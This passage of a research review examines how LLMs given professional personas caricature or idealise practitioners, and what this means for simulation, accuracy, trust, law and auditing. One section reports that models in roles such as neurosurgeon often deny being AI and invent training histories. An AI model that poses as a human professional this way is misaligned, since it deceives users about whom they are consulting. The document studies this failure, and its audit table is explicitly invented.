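Correct percentages for each item also don't ensure that a simulated person's answers fit together. Suppose a model states the correct proportions for each of ten items that measure tidiness, and researchers draw each answer separately. A simulated nurse who gives a tidy answer to one item is then no more likely than any other to give a tidy answer to the next. If real nurses' answers to different items correlate at 0.2, the standard deviation of their ten-item averages is 0.53 of a single item's. Among the simulated nurses it is only 0.32, so their trait scores vary 40% less than real nurses' scores, even though the answers to each item vary by the right amount. To avoid this, researchers need simulated individuals whose characteristics carry over from one answer to the next.

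### Adding detail to the description

A common way to make simulated individuals distinct is to write longer persona descriptions. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested whether the added detail has this effect. They started with age and gender, then added education, a decision-making style, and a personal background. Each persona answered the same questions about topics such as advertising and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each persona's answers and measured the average distance between personas.

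| Model | Age and gender | Plus education | Plus decision style | Plus background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 7.13 | 6.89 | 5.97 |
| Qwen 72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 7.55 | 6.33 | 5.90 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 7.11 | 6.78 | 5.82 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 7.89 | 7.17 | 6.43 |

In these models, every added attribute brought the personas closer together, but describing the same attributes in more words did not. In the post-trained Qwen model, the distance between personas was 14.57 with 15-token descriptions and 15.39 with descriptions of about 2,050 tokens.

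Post-training may have increased the contrast between sparse personas without making detailed ones more alike. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the problem worse, because the distances between personas fell by a larger percentage in post-trained models as detail was added. But those distances started larger than in the base models and ended about the same. If the initial contrast was exaggerated, added detail might even have made it more realistic. Distances between activations can't show whether it did, because there is no human baseline to compare them with.

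The study's comparisons with people are more informative. Pairs of social groups that disagreed more in real surveys did not reliably disagree more in the simulations, with correlations between −0.37 and 0.30. This was a hard test because the researchers chose pairs that disagreed strongly, which leaves less variation for a correlation to detect. In another test, personas with only an age and gender predicted whether marketing emails would get high or low engagement with 70% accuracy, compared with 59% for detailed customer profiles. But GPT-5.2 had invented those profiles, and the predictions were averages over many personas. A model could forecast a crowd's behaviour well in this way without any persona resembling a real person.

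Other studies found that this kind of detail makes little consistent difference. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), adding several demographic attributes to the prompt did not reliably bring the answers of two small models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, closer to Americans' survey answers. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) removed demographic and personality details from personas played by models such as Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 mini, and found no consistent effect on how well they reproduced changes in people's opinions. Giving a simulated nurse an age and a home town is therefore unlikely to be enough to make the nurse lifelike.

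### Simulating a varied population

Researchers can also simulate many people who differ in their jobs and faults. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025) did this to repeat the 2004 study behind the HEXACO model. In that study, 310 people rated how well each of 1,710 adjectives described them, and the researchers looked for groups of adjectives that went together. Mercer and colleagues replaced the people with 310 GPT-4 characters, whose biographies GPT-4 also wrote. The characters' mix of occupations roughly followed the census for England and Wales.

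The characters' answers only partly reproduced the six human traits. The most reliable solution had ten traits, with emotionality split into three. The answers were also too orderly, with the strongest link between an adjective and a trait at 0.91 in the six-trait solution, compared with 0.66 among people.

Mercer and colleagues also tested a population with less varied jobs. They asked GPT-4 for a "profession" instead of an "occupation" in each biography, and it produced only 83 different jobs, compared with 272 in the census-based population. Twenty of the characters were architects and 20 were entrepreneurs. The characters in the professional population were unanimous on 44 adjectives, including "dishonest", "unethical" and "untrustworthy", compared with only seven in the census-based population.

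The jobs may not be the main reason. The researchers asked GPT-4 for two positive facts and one negative fact about each character's personality, but for the professionals it tended to supply mild faults such as "bad time management". They corrected this for the census-based population, whose characters then differed in honesty. A model that invents its own practitioners can therefore idealise them before they answer any questions, and requiring real faults is an easy way to restore some variety.

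Researchers need human data to know how common each fault should be. For software developers, they could draw each character's extraversion from the distribution in the Estonian data. They would still have to check the characters' resulting scores, because models often exaggerate the traits they are given. Sampling traits this way could correct both the average and the spread, but only for the traits in the published data.

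Mercer and colleagues recommend detailed biographies because they found that characters with longer ones contradicted themselves less. For example, these characters were less likely to reject both an adjective and its opposite. But people contradict themselves too, and the study doesn't report how often, so greater consistency may have made the characters less lifelike.

### Using data from real people

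Data from real people can replace a model's guesses about what people are like. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play real people with known Big Five profiles. Its questionnaire scores closely matched theirs, but its answers were more consistent and separated more clearly by trait. The close match mainly shows that GPT-4 could follow a profile. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models a harder task, which was to complete nine other questionnaires as each of 816 people, based on that person's Big Five answers. The models reproduced the pattern of correlations between the questionnaires well.

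Predicting each person's answers is harder still. Peng and colleagues' simulated Americans varied too little, even with hundreds of each person's earlier answers. The team also compared these "digital twins" with simpler simulations, scoring accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with error measured as a fraction of the answer scale.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
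|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers would score 0.629 for accuracy. The full data improved the correlation but barely changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen, using the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both. With more data, it might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still off by one point, but the two answers are now in the right order and the right distance apart. Their average, which was correct before, is now one point too high.

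Interviews produced better results. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer spend about two hours asking each of 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys, personality tests and economic games. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4.1, simulates each participant.

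With only demographic facts, the model matched 60.4% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, about the same as always choosing the most common answer (59.3%). A short paragraph written by the person did no better, at 59.7%. An interview with the person raised the figure to 69.4%, and adding their answers to other survey questions raised it to 72.8%. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. A random fifth of the interview transcript was enough for most of the gain, giving 67.1%.

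Park and colleagues also measured errors in the average and the loss of variety separately.

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between items | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Detailed data therefore reduced both parts of the problem by about half. They also lowered the correlation between items, making the answers less tidy.

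The newer model may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but the questions matter too. Park and colleagues did not score survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the interviews still directly revealed the answers to about 10% of the scored questions and gave the model some basis for inferring another 40%. Peng and colleagues tested many new situations for which the earlier answers provided less information.

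The economic games support this explanation. Participants decided how much real money to share or contribute, and interviews and surveys did not help Claude Opus 5.5 predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with all the data, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. The simulated people's choices were also closer than real people's to those that would earn them the most money. A practitioner's life story may likewise help a model predict their opinions more than their decisions at work.

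### Training on human writing and answers

Retraining takes more effort, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-CHAT*, show that it can make some features of a personality more realistic and others less so. They started with 846,304 Facebook posts and their authors' Big Five scores. For each trait, they trained a small model to write like people in the top or bottom third. These small models then steered a larger one, Llama-3-70B, as it wrote replies in everyday conversations. At each step, the score for a possible next token was

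combined score = large model's score + 0.5 · small model's score

The researchers used the resulting 100,000 dialogues to train versions of Llama 3 to express high or low levels of each trait. These models therefore learned from human posts only indirectly, through machine-written dialogues that the posts had shaped.

Training brought the correlations between traits closer to those in people than prompting did. Two graduate students also judged the dialogues more realistic than a prompted model's 48% of the time and less realistic 10% of the time. But the trained models' personality scores were extreme. The table shows Llama-3-70B's scores averaged over the Big Five, on a scale from 1 to 5.

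| Method | Told to be high in a trait | Told to be low in a trait |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Ten example dialogues in the prompt | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Training on the dialogues | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Training on preferences between dialogues | 5.0 | 1.4 |

If scores follow a bell curve, people in the top third on a trait average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, a T-score of 61. A score of 5.0 means choosing the strongest answer to nearly every item. Li and colleagues count more pronounced traits as a success because they wanted models to express a trait clearly. The ten example dialogues may be a better way to simulate a lifelike practitioner, even though they need no training.

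Training on survey answers addresses the averages more directly. Park and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and their answers to the target questions. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, above Claude Opus 5.5's, and its averages and spread were also closer to people's. Training on demographics and answers alone gave only 62.2% accuracy, so the model still needed detailed information about each person. In the economic games, the trained model reduced its average error to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

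Training can also help a model predict which questions divide people. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict answers to 22 new questions in a Baltimore survey. They registered the predictions before anyone had answered, so the model could not have memorised the results. Each simulated resident was given a real resident's answers to 258 earlier questions. The model ranked the questions by average answer well, with a correlation of 0.71, but the simulated residents' answers differed too little, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 among real residents. Training on an earlier year's survey improved how well the model ranked the questions by variance, raising the correlation from 0.31 to as much as 0.44, but the trained model still understated how much people disagreed.

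### From the public to a profession

These methods had limited success with Facebook users, Baltimore residents and the American public, but that doesn't show they would work for nurses or judges, partly because professions differ so little. The error that remained after interviews and surveys was 0.16 standard deviations, or 1.6 T-score points. In the Estonian data, the standard deviation of occupations' average agreeableness is only about 1.4 points. An error of the same size in a simulation of nurses' personalities could hide a typical difference between nurses and everyone else, or create a false one.

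An error that was the same for everyone would be easier to correct. If the method made everyone seem 1.6 points too agreeable, researchers could simulate the general public in the same way, measure the error, and subtract it from the nurses' scores. This would not remove an error specific to nurses, and a professional role might well create one. The participants in these studies were simulated as themselves, whereas an instruction to answer "as a nurse" could bring back the archetype that the personal data had displaced.

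Researchers could test this by interviewing a few hundred nurses and simulating each one twice, once as the person in the interview and once with an added instruction to answer as a nurse. They should compare both versions with the nurses' own answers. They should also compare them with the nurses' decisions in realistic cases, because interviews did not improve predictions of choices in the economic games. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so 300 nurses would cost at least $18,000. The simulation is worth that price only if researchers have many further questions, since they could ask the nurses a few questions directly.

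Transcripts of nurses at work would be better training material for simulating decisions, since they record what nurses do as well as how they describe themselves. They would also include the small talk and mistakes that a job description leaves out. Testing a model trained on them would require nurses from other hospitals, since the model could otherwise pass by learning the habits of one workplace.

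## When does caricature matter in an assistant given a professional role?

How much a caricature matters depends on why someone gave the model a professional role. Researchers and trainers want a stand-in for real practitioners. A researcher who simulates nurses, for example, needs the model to reproduce their mistakes and disagreements, which a patient asking for advice would rather not get. Companies that run tutoring or health services want an assistant with a professional manner. Many users only hope that telling the model "you are an expert" will make its answers more accurate.

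### Standing in for real practitioners

Caricature matters in training exercises, surveys and product research because much of the simulation's purpose there is to show how practitioners differ. In the car crash case, GPT-5 always chose the expected law, while real judges often did not. A law student who rehearsed only with GPT-5 would get good practice at finding the right rule but none at persuading a judge who reads it differently.

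Testing a product on simulated users who vary too little can also miss a danger. Suppose one nurse in ten would click past a warning in new hospital software. A panel of 30 real nurses has a 96% chance of including at least one who would (1 − 0.9³⁰). If every simulated nurse gives the most common response, the chance is zero, however large the panel.

Idealisation does less harm when a company only wants to compare two designs. If simulated nurses rate both designs one point too high, the difference between the scores is still correct, unless the ratings reach the top of the scale. But the same error would distort an estimate of how many nurses approve of a design. The simulated security analysts' answers matched published surveys poorly in every year tested, which shows how unreliable such estimates can be.

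### Does an expert role make answers more accurate?

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, added roles to the system prompts of models from four families and asked 2,410 factual questions. The roles did not improve accuracy. Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results did improve it, but methods for predicting that role often did no better than choosing at random. Part of that gain was probably luck, since a model that gets many attempts at a question will sometimes be right by chance.

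*Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* matched the role to the subject of each college-level science question. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with no role, in percentage points.

| Model | Biologist on biology | Chemist on chemistry | Physicist on physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.7 | +2.2 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | +3.1 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.7 | −0.1 | −1.4 |

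Each subject had only 100 to 144 questions, so even the largest change amounted to fewer than five correct answers. Mismatched roles had much larger effects. In the role of an artist, GPT-3.5 answered 28% of the physics questions correctly, down from 54% with no role, and declined to answer 40%. It apparently played an artist who knows no physics. GPT-4o mini almost never declined, and its score fell by about 5 points in the artist role.

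The exact wording of a prompt can matter more than the profession. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks. Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered some scores by almost 30 points.

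Newer studies suggest that a role changes the kind of answer more than its quality. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short expert prompt and to 66.3% with a long one. In written tasks, expert prompts improved tone and layout but worsened answers to coding questions. The models they name are small and old, such as Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

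Xiao, Liu and colleagues (*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, 2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles, and another model graded the answers on a five-point scale. The most carefully chosen roles raised the grade for expert depth from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, leaving the overall average almost unchanged. Roles helped most with requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology. Prompts without a role did better on requests to explain a concept.

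*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test, and is also well controlled. The researchers took requests in which real users had assigned a role, wrote a version of each without it, and gave both versions to eight models. The role raised grades for expert depth by 8 to 20 points on a percentage scale in six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3. For instance, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about detecting sepsis in patients with brain injuries turned a generic answer into one that warned about the risks of giving these patients too much fluid.

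In all eight models, the professional role made answers less likely to follow exact instructions, such as using a required number of sentences or avoiding a certain word. The share of answers that met every requirement fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked the requirements, so a grader's taste can't explain the drop. It is unclear whether the roles made answers more factually correct, because the result reversed when a different model graded the answers.

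*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for following exact instructions, with average gains of about 11 to 15 points. However, that study altered personality traits inside small models instead of using role prompts, so the paired test by Ji and colleagues is the better guide for someone writing a prompt. A role may be worth adding to a request for expert advice, but not to a factual question or a task with strict formatting rules.

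### The case for an idealised professional

The best argument for an idealised assistant is that professions hold their own members to an ideal. Nursing schools teach patience even though nurses are sometimes impatient, and patients don't benefit when a nurse has a bad day. Differences between professionals can also be unfair, since the outcome of a court case shouldn't depend on which judge hears it.

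Clinicians' preferences give this argument some support. In *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians compared answers to risky questions from patients without knowing which ones came from a model in a medical role. When the clinicians were at least 50% confident, they preferred the medical role's answer 77.5% of the time. This is modest evidence, because the clinicians co-wrote the paper and saw only cases on which three language models had already agreed.

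The main objection is that a worker with an ideal manner can still make bad decisions. Abdullahi and colleagues also gave five medical models (four from the HuatuoGPT-o1 series and MedGemma-27B) the roles of emergency doctor and emergency nurse, and had them decide whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on 1,466 cases of suspected stroke, but lowered it by about 10 points on 201 routine cases.

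A likely reason is that the emergency roles made the models label more cases as emergencies, whether or not they were. In one model, the share of cases labelled emergencies rose by 21 percentage points. This helps when most patients need emergency care but does harm when most don't. Asking for a "cautious" or "bold" doctor did not reliably control the tendency, and in two models the bold doctor declared slightly more emergencies than the cautious one.

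Even an admirable trait can be excessive. The psychologist who rated clinicians' traits for Zeng and colleagues considered an exploratory stance desirable only in moderation. Calm could also be excessive if it keeps an assistant from reacting to a caller in danger. Jiang and colleagues suspected that their simulated teachers would handle crises badly, but their personality items and moral dilemmas could not establish this. Whether a professional role impairs a model's judgment in emotionally difficult cases is still unknown.

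Uniformity is also a problem in actual use, because it makes second opinions less useful. If two doctors each miss a diagnosis 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 1% of the time. Real doctors' mistakes overlap somewhat, but two assistants built on the same model with the same role may miss nearly all the same cases, in which case asking the second would leave the risk close to 10%.

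### What earns users' trust?

Designers have a reason to borrow a profession's authority. *Exploring health professionals' views on the depiction of conversational agents* notes that public respect for health professionals might make health chatbots more appealing. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), an experiment on health misconceptions, named its expert chatbot "Dr. Kerry" because earlier research had found that people change their beliefs more when they see signs of expertise.

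The effect of a title on trust may be small, though. In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) showed 494 Black women in the United States an animation of a scripted chatbot for breast cancer screening. The chatbot appeared as a doctor, as a breast cancer survivor, or as plain text with no character. Trust averaged 3.71 out of 5 for the doctor, 3.68 for the survivor and about 3.54 for the plain version. The difference between the doctor and the plain version was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the difference across all five versions, which also varied in politeness, was not (p = 0.29).

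The plain version had no name, face or profession, so comparing the doctor with the survivor is fairer. They differed by only 0.03 points. The doctor may have made people more willing to use the chatbot, averaging 3.72 to the survivor's 3.48. A simple test on the published figures gives p of about 0.04 for that difference, although this was not one of the study's planned comparisons. Several participants disliked the survivor's claim that a mammogram had saved its life, so an invented human history can also reduce trust.

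Users can take an assistant's manner as a sign of competence even when it has no professional title. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared two medical chatbots, Verity and Max. Participants often described Max's language as doctor-like, and one found Verity less believable because it gave patients more options than a typical Indian doctor would. Max's overall lead, at 54%, was not significant. Still, these comments suggest that users judge an assistant against their own image of a doctor, which may not favour good practice.

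A confident tone alone seems to affect trust less than accuracy does. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people rated medical advice in 15 written scenarios. Confident or tentative wording made little difference, but inaccurate advice lowered trust by about 2 points on a seven-point scale. Still, 36% of participants believed one piece of inaccurate advice about a headache with visual disturbance. The study did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and the researchers, not clinicians, decided which advice was accurate.

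Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result. In that experiment, 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side, and some saw a label such as "This chatbot is AI, not human". The labels changed how people perceived the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A professional role might produce different results, but a label alone is unlikely to be enough protection.

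Researchers could separate the effect of a doctor's title from that of a doctor-like manner by showing people the same advice in a plain or doctor-like style, with or without the title. They could adapt the design of *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, whose participants read a medical answer by either a physician or a chatbot, with one of the two randomly named as the author.

### Do models in professional roles admit to being AI?

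Models that normally identify themselves as AI often fail to do so when given a professional role. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open-weight models four questions about their expertise, including how they had acquired their knowledge. With no role or a plain assistant role, more than 99% of the answers acknowledged being an AI. Across four professional roles, the average was 36%, ranging from 60% for a financial adviser to 24% for a neurosurgeon. Only 4% of the first answers in the neurosurgeon role acknowledged being an AI. In one conversation, the model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

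These prompts invited such stories because the neurosurgeon prompt specified 25 years of experience and none of the questions asked directly whether the speaker was an AI. A bare job title may produce more honest answers. For example, Qwen 3 32B still named Alibaba as its developer when told to be an economist. Diep's results also don't cover closed models such as GPT or Claude.

Adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the neurosurgeon's rate from 23% to 67%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26%, and telling the model that it was "roleplaying" lowered it to 12%. But the effect of the added sentence ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of almost 90, so a developer can't assume that it will work on a particular model.

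An assistant can refer a user to a professional without admitting that it is an AI. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on mental health questions. Of 35,055 answers, 85% recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% stated that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. A patient could reasonably take a referral from "Dr. Kerry" as one doctor recommending another.

### Laws on AI that poses as a licensed practitioner

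California and Illinois passed laws on this in 2025, aimed at different problems. California's AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, extends the state's rules on health care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. Neither the system nor its advertising may use terms that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the state's licensing boards can enforce the law.

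Illinois restricts AI therapy itself as well as how it is presented. Its law, in force since August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative and supporting work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000. Amendments may have changed these terms since the law was enacted.

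A chatbot that openly calls itself an AI therapist might therefore satisfy California's law and still break Illinois's. A chatbot called "Dr. Kerry" could violate California's law even if its medical advice were excellent. A hidden role prompt is a harder case, but if the prompt tells the model to be a nurse and it tells a patient that it trained in a hospital, AB 489 seems to cover that reply, even if the company never advertised a nurse. The law applies only to health care professions, so it wouldn't cover an AI that posed as a financial adviser or a lawyer, though other laws might.

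### Auditing one role

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to answer its advice line in the role of a nurse. Before testing it, the hospital should decide which differences from real nurses it would accept. It might welcome greater patience, but not unnecessary emergency referrals or invented qualifications.

The model should complete every task under three conditions: with no role, as a nurse, and in an unrelated job such as librarian. Comparing the nurse with the librarian shows whether an effect is specific to nursing or comes from role prompts in general. Each role needs several wordings, and those for the nurse should include the exact prompt the hospital plans to use. If the rate of unnecessary referrals ranged from 18% to 50% across the nurse wordings, the average would reveal little about the effect of the word "nurse".

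For the human baseline, about 200 nurses from several hospitals would answer the same questions anonymously and outside any hiring process. The percentage choosing an option in a single case would then have a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. The questionnaire should include pairs of equally desirable statements.

The work tasks matter more. They should include mild as well as urgent cases, because the emergency roles in *The Persona Paradox* had opposite effects on the two. Each case should come in two versions with identical medical facts, one from a calm caller and one from a distressed caller. This would test whether the caller's distress changes the model's judgment more or less than it changes a nurse's. An independent panel of clinicians should settle the correct decision for each case beforehand, since the average nurse may be wrong.

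The table shows invented results for such an audit.

| Measure | Nurses | Model, no role | Model as nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness (T-score) | 52 | 61 | 63 |
| Urgent cases sent to emergency care | 90% | 86% | 97% |
| Mild cases sent to emergency care | 12% | 15% | 34% |
| Extra emergency referrals when the caller is distressed | 8 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Average disagreement per case | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

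The control makes it possible to divide each gap into two parts:

model as nurse − nurses = (model with no role − nurses) + (model as nurse − model with no role)

The role added 2 of the 11 points in the conscientiousness gap, and the other 9 were there without it. For mild cases, the role added 19 of the 22 points. Rewriting the role prompt might therefore fix the unnecessary referrals but would do little about the saintly questionnaire scores.

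However, without the role, the assistant would send fewer callers with urgent problems to emergency care. If 50 of every 1,000 callers have an urgent problem, the role sends five or six more of them, but it also sends about 180 more people who don't need to go. The hospital has to decide whether the additional urgent cases justify the unnecessary visits, and it can't determine that from the questionnaire scores.

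Disagreement is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that send the caller to emergency care. It is 0 when all the answers agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. Calculating it for each case reveals differences that average referral rates can hide. If half the nurses would refer each of two callers, while the model always refers the first and never the second, the nurses and the model have the same average referral rate of 50%, but disagreement on each case is 0.25 for the nurses and 0 for the model. The model's low disagreement would disqualify it as a simulated panel of nurses, but on an advice line, giving the same answer to the same problem is desirable if the answer is right.

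The audit should also include exact instructions like those Ji and colleagues used, and questions about the assistant's training and identity at several points in a conversation. Diep recommends repeating disclosure tests whenever the model or its prompt changes. The same applies to the rest of the audit, because a new version of the model could make different referrals even if the hospital keeps the same prompt.
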